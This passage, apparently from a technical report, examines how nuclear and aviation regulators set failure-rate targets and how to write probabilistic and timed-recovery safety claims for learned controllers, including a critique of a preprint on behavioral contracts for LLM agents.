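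| 24 | Failure of a control component leaves a protection system that still meets all its requirements |
| 25 | The protection system keeps fuel within limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control reactivity |
| 29 | Protection and reactivity control have an "extremely high probability" of working during expected disturbances |

Criterion 29 resembles the aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable. The FAA's circular quantifies "extremely improbable" as one in a billion per flight hour, but Appendix A gives no number for "extremely high probability".

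Under Criteria 24 and 25, what an applicant must show about a learned controller depends heavily on whether it is part of the control system or the protection system. Suppose a neural network moves the control rods to follow changes in electricity demand. It is part of the control system, so the applicant assumes that it malfunctions and shows that the protection system can handle the malfunction. The network's failure rate isn't needed for this purpose. If the network instead triggered reactor trips, it would be part of the protection system, and the applicant would have to show directly that it is reliable.

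The difficulty with the control-system route is deciding what counts as a "single malfunction" of a network. Criterion 25 gives the example of accidental withdrawal of control rods, which is easy to apply to one stuck motor. A network that commands several groups of rods could move them together in a pattern that no single motor would produce. The applicant would have to analyse the worst sequence the network could command, or install simple interlocks that restrict which rods it can move and how fast.

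The criteria also tolerate some misbehaviour if the plant recovers. Under criterion 12, power oscillations that could push fuel past its limits must either be impossible or be ones that the plant can "reliably and readily" detect and suppress. This is close in spirit to a claim about timed recovery, although it includes neither a probability nor a deadline. (The operating rules of each plant do set deadlines, for repairing equipment that is out of service.)

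Appendix A states that it is incomplete. The issues it leaves unsettled include "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. Four copies of one network all misreading the same unusual input would be such a failure.

### Risk figures for the whole plant

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) contains the main American risk guidelines. It applies when the owner of a light-water reactor, one cooled by ordinary water, asks the NRC to approve a change to the reactor's licensed design or operation. The owner carries out a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the frequency of each initiating event, such as a burst pipe, with the chance that the equipment meant to deal with it fails.

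The guidelines use two totals. Core damage frequency is how often the fuel would suffer serious damage. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could evacuate.

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Calculated increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
| --- | --- | --- |
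| Below $10^{-6}$ | Below $10^{-7}$ | Considers the change even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show totals below $10^{-4}$ (core damage) and $10^{-5}$ (release) |
| Above $10^{-5}$ | Above $10^{-6}$ | Does not normally consider the change |

The NRC calls these boundaries indicative and uses its discretion to decide cases near them. They derive from its 1986 safety goals, which set the acceptable risk from nuclear plants at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

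Keeping the increase in risk small is only one of five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption, preserve defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one), and keep sufficient safety margins. The owner must then monitor its effects. A very low risk estimate therefore does not justify a protection system that a single failure can disable.

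A reactor-year has 8,760 hours, so a large early release frequency of $10^{-5}$ per year is about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. This is close to the aviation figure only by coincidence. The nuclear figure is a total over every cause of a large early release at one plant, while the aviation figure applies to a single failure condition, and an aircraft may have a hundred of them.

The guidelines do show how an unreliable control system can matter even when the protection system is sound. Suppose an owner installs a learned controller for the water supply to the steam generators, and its mistakes cause two extra trips a year. If the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, the reactor will fail to trip $2 \times 10^{-5}$ times a year more than before. If every such failure damaged the core, the increase would be above the level that the NRC normally considers. If a backup prevented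 core damage in 99 of 100 cases, the increase would be $2 \times 10^{-7}$, comfortably in the lowest band. (These are illustrative numbers, and they leave out the other risk in each trip, which is that the cooling systems fail afterwards.)

The owner has to justify the figure of two trips a year, which for a new network is much harder than doing the multiplication. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model, uncertainty about the model itself, and uncertainty about what the model leaves out. Ordinary equipment data help with the numbers, but a network's unknown weaknesses mostly fall under what the model leaves out, because analysts cannot assign a frequency to a plant condition that nobody realised would make the network err.

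### When the reactor does not trip

NRC staff once recommended an objective of $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year for anticipated transients without scram that have serious consequences. An anticipated transient without scram occurs when a reactor fails to shut down after a disturbance that operators expect at least once in a plant's life, such as a turbine trip. The staff estimated that the rate of such events with serious consequences would be about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, 200 times the objective. They considered it impractical to make the disturbances rare enough to meet the objective, and nobody had proposed a completely acceptable second scram system, so they recommended equipment that would limit the consequences.

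The industry resisted, and it and the regulator exchanged studies through the 1970s without result, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts. Then real reactors failed to shut down. At Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama, in June 1980, 76 of 185 control rods did not go fully in because water had collected in pipes that needed to be empty for the rods to move.

On 25 February 1983 the automatic trip failed at Salem 1 in New Jersey. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 30 seconds later, and the NRC reports that no core damage or release occurred. Salem had two trip breakers in series, and opening either of them would have dropped the rods. Both stuck because the same poorly maintained part had failed in each. They had also stuck three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. Multiplying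 the two breakers' failure probabilities would not have accounted for this shared cause.

The NRC adopted a rule in June 1984. It is still in force as section 50.62, in the eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, and its requirements vary with the type of reactor:

| Reactor | Required equipment |
| --- | --- |
| All pressurised-water reactors | Equipment, diverse from the trip system, that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and trips the turbine |
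| Pressurised-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox | In addition, a diverse scram system |
| Boiling-water reactors | A diverse system for inserting the rods, a system that injects a boron solution to absorb neutrons, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps |

The rule does not include the staff's objective of $10^{-6}$ or any other failure probability. It requires the backup equipment to work "in a reliable manner" and the diverse trip and rod-insertion equipment to be independent of the ordinary trip system. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the rule too little and too late, since other measures had reduced the hazard by then.

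The rule requires the backup to use separate and different equipment from the sensor output onwards, so the trip system and its backup may share sensors. For a learned controller, this is the most important detail. If a drifting sensor caused a network to make an error, the backup could receive the same false reading. An applicant who relied on a diverse backup to catch a network's errors would have to go beyond this rule and show that the backup did not depend on the same measurements.

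NRC staff have also multiplied probabilities for successive trips. The NRC's *Issue 90 Technical Specifications Anticipatory Trips* considers accidents at low power in which pressure ejects a control rod from the core. The staff took a frequency of $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ ejections per reactor-year and asked how much the risk would change if certain trips failed once in 100 demands instead of once in 10,000, with another trip failing once in 10,000:

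$$5.5 \times 10^{-7} \times (10^{-2} - 10^{-4}) \times 10^{-4} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-13} \text{ per reactor-year.}$$

That is one event in nearly two trillion years. This is fine as a rough argument that an issue has low priority, because the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the decision. It would be a poor basis for certifying a controller, where the whole case might rest on the product.

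### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since 29 April 2026, reactor applicants in the United States have been able to use Part 53, which the NRC (2026) announced in March as its first new reactor licensing framework in decades. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that applicants may still use the older Parts 50 and 52 instead.

Risk assessment is central to Part 53, whereas under the older parts it mostly complements the other rules. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that applicants now propose their own comprehensive risk measures and targets for them. The designer of a new reactor could therefore start with a target for the whole plant and derive how much risk a learned controller may contribute. The controller's failure probability would then have a clearer role than it has under Appendix A, but it would be no easier to measure.

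A much larger revision is still a proposal. The NRC published it on 16 July 2026 under a presidential order to overhaul its regulations, and Power Magazine counts 17 separate measures in it. In the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, three of the changes would matter to a learned controller:

- Applicants could depart from the general design criteria without requesting an exemption.
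- They could replace other prescriptive acceptance criteria with risk-informed ones of their own.
- Plant owners could use calculated risk to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or equipment malfunctions, which is part of the test for making it without prior NRC approval.

The proposal would also sort accidents by the frequency of the event that starts them. According to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in August, applicants would analyse the more frequent events with traditional conservative methods and the rarer ones under realistic assumptions. They would not need to analyse the rarest events unless a regulation names them. A regulation does name failure to trip, and the NRC would leave its treatment unchanged.

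An alternative acceptance criterion would have to provide the same level of safety as the one it replaced. An applicant who wanted to put a network in a protection system without meeting the single-failure rule would therefore need a convincing estimate of the network's failure probability. The NRC has asked for comments on whether the proposed test for modifications works at plants with digital systems. It expects to publish the final rule in December 2026.

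A discussion in the NRC's files from 2002 covers the option of replacing the requirements for redundancy, diversity and independence with an overall reliability goal for each system or function. If the NRC had done this, applicants would now have something closer to the aviation table. Salem is a good argument against the change, because the plant's engineers would probably have calculated a very low failure probability for two breakers in series.

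*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (NRC, 2025) also proposes updating the NRC's standard for safety systems to the latest edition of IEEE 603. The NRC's review plan for trip systems (1997) already lists defence against common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several digital channels at once, among its acceptance criteria.

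### British targets and limits on claims

ONR publishes its expectations in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, which it issued in 2014 and revised in 2020. Most of the numerical targets pair a Basic Safety Level, which a new facility should at least meet, with a stricter Basic Safety Objective. Once a design meets the objective, inspectors need not press for further improvements, although the law still requires the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

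| Measure, per year | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death from accidents on the site, for a person outside it | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Accidents at one facility that could give someone outside a dose above 1 sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

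These targets cover a facility or a site and do not directly limit any single controller, but ONR's guidance on reliability claims does. In its principles, ONR advises that applicants should not generally claim a probability of common-cause failure below one in 100,000 demands, even for a simple system, because available data and methods cannot support a stronger claim. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. In the two-out-of-four example, ONR would therefore disregard the calculated $4 \times 10^{-9}$ and allow at best $10^{-5}$.

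The international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about $10^{-4}$ per demand for a single software system, even one developed to the strictest standards. ONR has used the same figure in its guidance on computer-based safety systems. It expects an applicant to justify such a claim in two ways. *Production excellence* means showing that the developers worked to appropriate standards at every stage, and making up for any gaps. *Independent confidence-building* means having people outside the development team examine and test the finished product.

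A learned controller would do badly on production excellence because nobody can trace its weights to requirements, which is also why it fails the aviation software process. Independent testing is still possible, but the safety case would have to rely on it more. ONR has not published a separate limit for neural networks. Since it accepts only weaker reliability claims for novel and complex systems, an applicant would be unwise to expect it to accept a claim as strong as $10^{-4}$.

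The Sizewell B power station, which started up in 1995, was the UK's first serious test of software in a reactor's main protection system. Its Primary Protection System runs roughly 100,000 lines of code on microprocessors. The developers originally sought a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand. Independent teams analysed the source code mathematically, compared it with the program stored in the computer's memory chips, and ran many simulated demands. Even so, the final safety case claimed only $10^{-3}$.

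That claim was sufficient because Sizewell B also has a Secondary Protection System, which uses magnetic logic elements instead of software and covers the more frequent faults. Suppose that a fault occurs once a year, that the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the secondary fails once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on the same fault about $10^{-7}$ times a year. The designers needed only a weak claim for the software because they already had a different kind of backup, and this is probably the most useful precedent in this field for a learned controller.

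British regulators applied the same reasoning to the EPR, the French-designed reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C. They objected that its safety depended too heavily on computers and that its designers overstated how reliable those computers were. The designers lowered their reliability claims and added a backup safety system without computers.

### IEC 61508 levels, per demand and per hour

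IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions by safety integrity level. Each level has one target failure range for protection that acts at most once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
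| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree when a protection system faces about one demand a year. The system from the earlier conversion, which fails once in 10,000 demands and so about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ times per hour, is at the strict end of level 3 in both columns. One plant would have such a failure about once in 10,000 years, and a fleet of 100 plants about once a century. A backup that failed independently and worked in 99% of those cases would reduce each plant's rate to $10^{-6}$ a year.

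The table in IEC 61508 ends at $10^{-9}$ per hour, so the standard does not provide for claims of a lower failure rate. This is also the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which an aircraft's most critical functions must meet.

The integrity levels in IEC 61508 apply only indirectly to nuclear plants. A separate standard, IEC 61513, adapts the ideas of IEC 61508 to nuclear instrumentation, and nuclear designers class functions by their importance to safety instead of assigning integrity levels. British operators do use the levels when they assess bought-in instruments that contain software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 or above.

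### How long the plant must manage without its operators

ONR's principles call for automatic protection that works without human action against any fault that develops quickly, typically within 30 minutes. The American criteria also require automatic reactor trips. For later operator actions, NRC reviewers compare the time the crew needs with the time available, rather than applying a universal waiting period.

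The operators at Salem acted within 30 seconds, but a British safety case could not have relied on them to do so. The British rule is stricter than the one in aviation, where an applicant may assume that pilots respond correctly if the alert is clear and the workload reasonable. A learned controller in a reactor would therefore need an automatic backup for every fast error, even if experienced operators usually caught such errors in the simulator.

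After a trip, the plant has to stay shut down and cooled for days. Operators have a larger role during this period, and a controller could help them by recommending which pump to start while leaving the decision to them. It could also mislead them, so its advice still needs to be assessed despite the 30-minute rule.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its principles are not binding. The three regulators advise developers to start from established safety engineering, to consider how people will work with the system, and to manage it throughout its life, including after its data or surroundings change. They expect more caution when a system is more autonomous or its failure would have worse consequences.

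The regulators saw no established way to assign a failure probability to an AI component. They looked instead to the design of the larger system, in which conventional equipment can contain the AI's errors. This is consistent with how they treated ordinary software at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, and it favours using a learned controller in the control system, with conventional protection as a backup.

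The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sets out a scale of autonomy. At the lowest level that involves AI, the system offers insight and people decide. At the highest, it operates without human involvement. A learned controller that moves control rods by itself would be near the top of this scale, even if the reactor's protection system were entirely conventional.

The NRC's recent work on AI has been mainly about its own staff. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency will measure success by reduced administrative work and faster access to information. At its AI workshop in September 2026, its chief AI officer spoke of inspectors spending less time on paperwork and reviewers finding documents sooner, neither of which helps an applicant license a learned controller.

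As of October 2026, none of the three regulators appears to have announced approving a learned controller for a power reactor's control or protection system. The first applicant will have no nuclear precedent for the evidence required, though some of it may soon be easier to obtain. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that a rule finalised in early October lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the US energy and defence departments. A developer could try a learned controller on one of those reactors and submit the results. The NRC would still review them independently, and the applicant would still have to meet the same safety requirements.

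## Writing the claim: hard limits, soft limits and recovery deadlines

Once an applicant knows the required failure rate, the next step is to write a claim that an assessor can compare with it. The wording needs care when a controller may briefly exceed its soft limit, because small changes can alter the permitted failure rate a thousandfold.

### Chance constraints

The simplest probabilistic claim is a chance constraint, a requirement that the system may break only with a stated small probability. In the approach example, let $y_t$ be the aircraft's distance from the prescribed path at decision $t$, and let the approach last $T$ decisions. A chance constraint on the hard limit is

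$$\Pr\big(y_t \le 40 \text{ m for every } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The words "for every $t$" have to be inside the probability. If they are outside, the claim is only that the aircraft has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being beyond 40 m at any given decision. Suppose that chance is one in 3,600. An aircraft that is beyond the limit for one second of every hour meets the claim, and so does one that is beyond it for a whole hour once in 3,600 hours, although the first fails far more often. An assessor who knows only the per-decision figure has to assume the worse case, so at one decision per second, $10^{-9}$ per decision could mean $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour.

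Both versions cover the aircraft's position only at its decisions, which are one second apart. The aircraft could be 38 m out at one decision, pass 40 m, and be back at 38 m by the next. At 5 m per second, it can go at most 2.5 m out and 2.5 m back between decisions, so a claim that covers only the decisions should use a limit of 37.5 m.

A chance constraint suits the hard limit but is too coarse for the soft limit, because it would count one second at 11 m and a minute at 39 m as equal failures. The claim needs a recovery deadline to permit the brief violation while still ruling out the long one.

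### The two conditions of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

The preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines a probability with a deadline. It addresses agents built on large language models. These agents are programs that choose actions, such as sending a message or querying a database, by generating text. A developer gives the agent a contract with hard constraints, such as never revealing personal data, and soft constraints, such as keeping a professional tone.

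At each step $t$, $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ is the share of hard constraints that the agent meets and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ is the share of soft ones. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of $T$ steps if, starting from any state that meets the contract's preconditions, it fulfils two conditions:

$$\Pr\big(C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ for every } t \le T\big) \ge p,$$

$$\Pr\big(\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1 - \delta,\ C_{\text{soft}}(t') \ge 1 - \delta \text{ for some } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } \min(t + k, T)\big) \ge p.$$

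The hard condition is an ordinary chance constraint. Under the soft condition, the agent may break up to a fraction $\delta$ of its soft constraints at any time, and if it breaks more, it has $k$ steps to get back to $\delta$ or below. The approach example has one hard limit and one soft limit, so the fraction of each broken is either 0 or 1 and $\delta$ has no effect. The claim then has two parts, each holding with probability at least $p$: the aircraft never goes beyond 40 m, and whenever it is outside 10 m, it is back within 10 m at most $k$ decisions later.

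These are two separate probabilities. If $p$ is 0.99 and the two kinds of failure never happen in the same session, both conditions hold in only 98% of sessions.

Bhardwaj distinguishes constraints on the agent's state from constraints on its actions. A developer can sometimes state a limit on actions without attaching a probability. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules deterministically at the point where the agent acts. Similarly, a simple filter could block any command from a learned controller to bank more steeply than 30 degrees. The filter could not enforce the 40 m limit directly, because the wind also moves the aircraft.

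Bhardwaj also relates the two conditions to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which engineers use to state properties that software can check on a mathematical model of a system. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}^{\le k}$ for "at some point within $k$ steps", they become

$$P_{\ge p}\big[\mathbf{G}\,(C_{\text{hard}} = 1)\big],$$

$$P_{\ge p}\big[\mathbf{G}\,(C_{\text{soft}} < 1 - \delta \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}^{\le k}\, C_{\text{soft}} \ge 1 - \delta)\big].$$

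The session length $T$ has disappeared, and it needs to go back in. Without it, "always" means forever, and a controller with any fixed chance of failing each hour will fail eventually. No real aircraft could meet either formula for any $p$ above zero. (Strictly, the second formula belongs to PCTL*, a larger logic, because it nests two timing operators under one probability.)

### Earlier definitions of timed recovery

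*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defined recovery with a deadline before Bhardwaj did. Bhardwaj does not cite it, and believes that $k$ is the first bounded recovery period to appear as an explicit parameter in a definition of contract satisfaction. That may be true of software contracts, which usually treat a violation simply as a failure, but it is not true of control engineering.

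Chen and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. For a requirement $\varphi$, such as "within 10 m of the path", they define resilience as

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi \ \mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi.$$

The operator $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". A system that violates $\varphi$ must satisfy it again within time $\alpha$ and keep satisfying it for at least time $\beta$. The first property is called recoverability and the second durability.

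Their method also measures by how much time the system meets or misses each requirement. In one test, a simulated drone delivered packages to two rooftops. The load made it spiral as it climbed, and it repeatedly came closer than 1.5 m to a building. The drone had four seconds to recover and then had to keep its distance for at least four seconds. In one of the worst episodes, it recovered 0.25 seconds too late but then kept its distance for 5.8 seconds longer than required. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) later used the same definition to search for control strategies that recover well.

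Bhardwaj's soft condition has the same form as a template that Chen and colleagues considered, in which the system must return to compliance within a set interval whenever it breaks the requirement. They rejected the template because it does not require the system to stay compliant afterwards. PCTL, which dates from 1994, could already express both a probability and a limit on the number of steps.

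Bhardwaj's contribution is mainly to combine a probability, a tolerance and a recovery deadline in one contract, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. Chen and colleagues judge one recorded trajectory at a time and attach no probability. The combined contract helps applicants who have to write all three down, but the idea of timed recovery doesn't rest on a single preprint.

### The 1,980 test sessions

Bhardwaj tested the contracts on language models acting as financial advisers. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the models under test, judged each reply against 12 constraints. When an agent under contract broke a soft constraint, the software asked it once to correct its reply. The four experiments used ten financial tasks and add up to 1,980 sessions:

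| Experiment | Sessions | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models with and without a contract, six turns each | 420 | 5.2–6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, 0–0.3 without |
| Four models with and without a contract, 12 turns each | 240 | Recovery succeeded 100% of the time for two models, 50% for a third and 17% for the fourth |
| Four models under three kinds of adversarial prompt | 720 | With a contract, models met at least 91% of hard constraints on average after the attack |
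| Four models with parts of the contract removed | 600 | Removing recovery lowered a combined reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.2 |

None of these results is an estimate of $p$. Bhardwaj reports hard compliance of 88% to 100% for agents under contract, but this is the average share of hard constraints met, whereas $p$ is the share of sessions in which the agent breaks none. $p$ can't be higher than that average and may be far lower. Mistral Large 3 met 88.2% of its hard constraints on average but broke them 4.23 times per session, so it may have failed the hard condition in most sessions. Three models broke none in the main comparison, but with 30 sessions each, that supports only a failure probability below about 10% at 95% confidence, which is far too weak to show that $p$ is 0.99.

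The figure of 0–0.3 soft violations for agents without a contract comes from running the evaluator over their sessions afterwards. Since it found almost none, the simplest explanation is that the agents under contract broke more soft constraints, or that the evaluator treated the two groups differently. This is hard to reconcile with Bhardwaj's argument that agents without a contract were breaking soft constraints unnoticed and that the contract made this visible.

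Recovery rates were also unstable. Mistral Large 3 recovered 17% of the time in the 12-turn sessions and 100% under the full contract in the last experiment, which had six turns. An applicant couldn't assume that a recovery rate measured in one setting would hold in another, even for the same model and contract. The definition is worth borrowing for aircraft, but the measured figures are of no use there.

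### From sessions to flight hours

For safety-critical uses, Bhardwaj suggests a $p$ of at least 0.99, which allows up to one failure per 100 sessions. If each session is one approach and each flight has one approach, this is $10^{-2}$ per flight hour under the FAA's convention, ten million times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The hypothetical fleet from the aviation example flies 60 million hours, or 24 million flights of 2.5 hours each, so the claim would allow the fleet to cross the hard limit 240,000 times.

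For a controller that works throughout the flight, the conversion depends on the length of the session. If a session lasts $H$ hours and failures are rare,

$$\text{failures per hour} \approx \frac{1 - p}{H}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, six-minute sessions allow one failure every ten hours, and ten-hour sessions allow one every thousand hours. The hourly failure limit therefore can't be calculated from a claim that gives $p$ but no session length.

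Bhardwaj also derives a bound on how much recovery helps. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent is compliant at any one step, and let $r$ be the probability that it recovers in time after a violation. An unrecovered violation at a given step then has probability $(1-q)(1-r)$. The probability of at least one in $T$ steps cannot exceed the sum over the steps, so

$$\Pr(\text{no unrecovered violation}) \ge 1 - T(1-q)(1-r).$$

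In Bhardwaj's example, $q = 0.99$, $r = 0.95$ and $T = 100$. Without recovery, the probability that the agent completes the session with no violation is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With recovery, the bound is $1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.95$.

Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but that compares an exact probability with a lower bound. If all the steps and recoveries were independent, the exact probability with recovery would be $(1 - 0.0005)^T$, which still decays exponentially, but about 20 times more slowly. For an hour of flight, with $T = 3{,}600$, the subtracted term is 1.8 and the bound is −0.8, which is useless because probabilities can't be negative. The exact probability would be about 0.17, so the controller would be far too unreliable anyway.

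One advantage of the bound for certification is that adding up the probabilities of failure at each step gives a valid upper limit even when the steps are not independent, so glare that lasts for several seconds does not invalidate it. The bound only requires an accurate value of $r$, the rate of successful recovery from violations that actually occur, including those whose cause also hampers recovery.

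To keep unrecovered violations to $10^{-9}$ per hour by this bound, the applicant would need

$$(1-q)(1-r) \le \frac{10^{-9}}{3600} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-13}.$$

With Bhardwaj's recovery rate of 95%, the controller could break its soft limit at only one step in 180 billion. It is easier to see what this demands by counting excursions instead of steps, which also avoids counting a three-second excursion three times. If every unrecovered excursion is treated as catastrophic, the two rates trade off like this:

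| How often excursions begin | Largest allowed chance that recovery fails |
| --- | --- |
| Once an hour | 1 in a billion |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Once in 50 million hours | 1 in 20 |

A recovery mechanism that works 95% of the time reduces the probability of failure by only a factor of 20, but the controller may miss the target by a factor of a million.

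### Behaviour that the claim would allow

Even with a very high $p$, an aircraft could satisfy Bhardwaj's soft condition while spending most of its time outside its soft limit, because a single compliant step counts as recovery. With $k = 4$, it could repeatedly spend four seconds outside the limit and one second inside. It would meet every deadline but be outside the limit for 2,880 seconds of every hour.

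The durability requirement from Chen and colleagues fixes this. If $\varphi$ is "within 10 m", the improved condition is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\varphi \Rightarrow R_{k,\beta}(\varphi)\big).$$

Whenever the aircraft is outside, it must return within $k$ steps and then stay inside for at least $\beta$. This condition applies $R$ only while the aircraft is outside. Chen and colleagues suggest applying $R$ at every moment to cover repeated recoveries, but that is too strict here. The last compliant second before a new excursion would fail because $\beta$ compliant seconds do not follow it.

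With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 30$, the aircraft can be outside at most about 12% of the time. It could still make more than 100 excursions an hour and recover properly from each one. Neither definition limits the number of excursions, so the applicant has to add a limit on their rate.

The soft condition does not limit depth either. Excursions to 11 m and 39 m count the same if they last equally long. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhardwaj bounds a drift score that combines the share of broken constraints with how far the agent's actions depart from a reference pattern. In the model, random noise disturbs the score and enforcement pulls it back, so its average settles at a fixed level. The 12-turn sessions only partly fit this. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns, then rose to 0.17 by the twelfth. Limiting the average would do little to protect an aircraft in any case, because the worst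 excursion is the one that reaches the hard limit. The model also gives a probability for unusually high scores, but it assumes a normal distribution, which is least reliable for very rare events.

The tolerance $\delta$ can hide a serious violation because it limits the fraction of constraints broken, regardless of the harm each violation causes. Suppose the controller has ten soft limits, nine for passenger comfort and one for distance from the path. With $\delta = 0.1$, it may break any one of them indefinitely, so it could fly the entire approach 39 m from the path without triggering the recovery deadline. For a safety claim, the applicant should set $\delta$ to zero or write a separate condition for each limit that matters.

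An applicant could also make the claim look better than it is by narrowing the preconditions. The probabilities cover only sessions that start in a permitted state, so excluding approaches in strong crosswinds could raise $p$ without improving the controller. An aviation authority would expect the preconditions to include every situation in which the aircraft is allowed to use the controller.

### Deriving the recovery deadline from physical margins

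Bhardwaj leaves the choice of $k$ to whoever deploys the agent and gives three steps as an example. There may be no better method for an agent that gives financial advice, since physics can't be used to calculate how many unprofessional replies a customer will tolerate. The choice is easier for an aircraft because its hard and soft limits apply to the same distance. It has to cross the soft limit before it reaches the hard one, and the time it takes to get from one to the other determines the longest safe deadline.

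The deadline should expire while the aircraft is still inside the hard limit, even if it has been moving outward at full speed the whole time. Let $M$ be the distance between the two limits, $B$ a reserve that the aircraft must still have when the deadline expires, $v$ the fastest outward drift, $d$ the delay before the controller notices the excursion, and $\Delta$ the time between decisions. Then

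$$k \le \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\frac{M - B}{v} - d\right),$$

rounded down to a whole number.

In the approach example, $M$ is 30 m, $v$ is 5 m per second and $\Delta$ is one second. The aircraft might cross the soft limit just after a decision, so the controller could take up to one second to notice. With a reserve of 5 m,

$$k \le \frac{30 - 5}{5} - 1 = 4.$$

In the worst case, the aircraft is already 15 m from the path when the controller detects the excursion. The deadline expires four seconds later, when the aircraft is 35 m from the path and has 5 m left.

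The reserve has to cover the distance the aircraft travels while something else stops the drift. A reserve of five metres allows only one second for this at full speed. If a backup controller could need up to 15 m to stop the aircraft, the longest deadline would be two steps. A faster drift also shortens the deadline. With the original reserve and a drift of 7.5 m per second, the formula gives 2.3, so $k$ would again be 2.

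The deadline must also be long enough for the aircraft to meet it. Suppose the controller notices the excursion at 15 m and takes another second to stop the outward movement, at 20 m. If the aircraft returns at 5 m per second, it is back within 10 m three steps after the controller noticed. If it returns at only 2.5 m per second, it needs five steps and misses the deadline, although it was never near the hard limit. Moving the soft limit in to 5 m would solve this, because the larger margin allows $k = 5$ and the same manoeuvre still takes five steps. However, the aircraft would cross the tighter limit more often.

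### Separate rates for recovered and unrecovered excursions

(p, δ, k)-satisfaction uses the same $p$ for both conditions, so the applicant has to add the separate rates that the aviation severity classes require. For the approach controller, with $k = 4$ and $\beta = 30$, the claim might look like this:

| Event during an approach | Assumed class | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft goes beyond 10 m, returns within four steps and stays inside for at least 30 | Major | $10^{-5}$ |
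| It returns within four steps but goes out again within 30 | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ |
| It is still outside after four steps | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ |
| It goes beyond 40 m | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ |

(The classes are illustrative, and an applicant would have to justify them in the functional hazard assessment.)

Treating every missed deadline as catastrophic is conservative, because many aircraft that miss the deadline would still turn back before 40 m. It also makes the claim easier to check. If the drift never exceeds 5 m per second, an aircraft needs at least six seconds to get from the soft limit to the hard limit, and the deadline expires within five seconds. An aircraft therefore always misses the deadline before it crosses the hard limit, so evidence that missed deadlines are rare enough also covers the hard limit.

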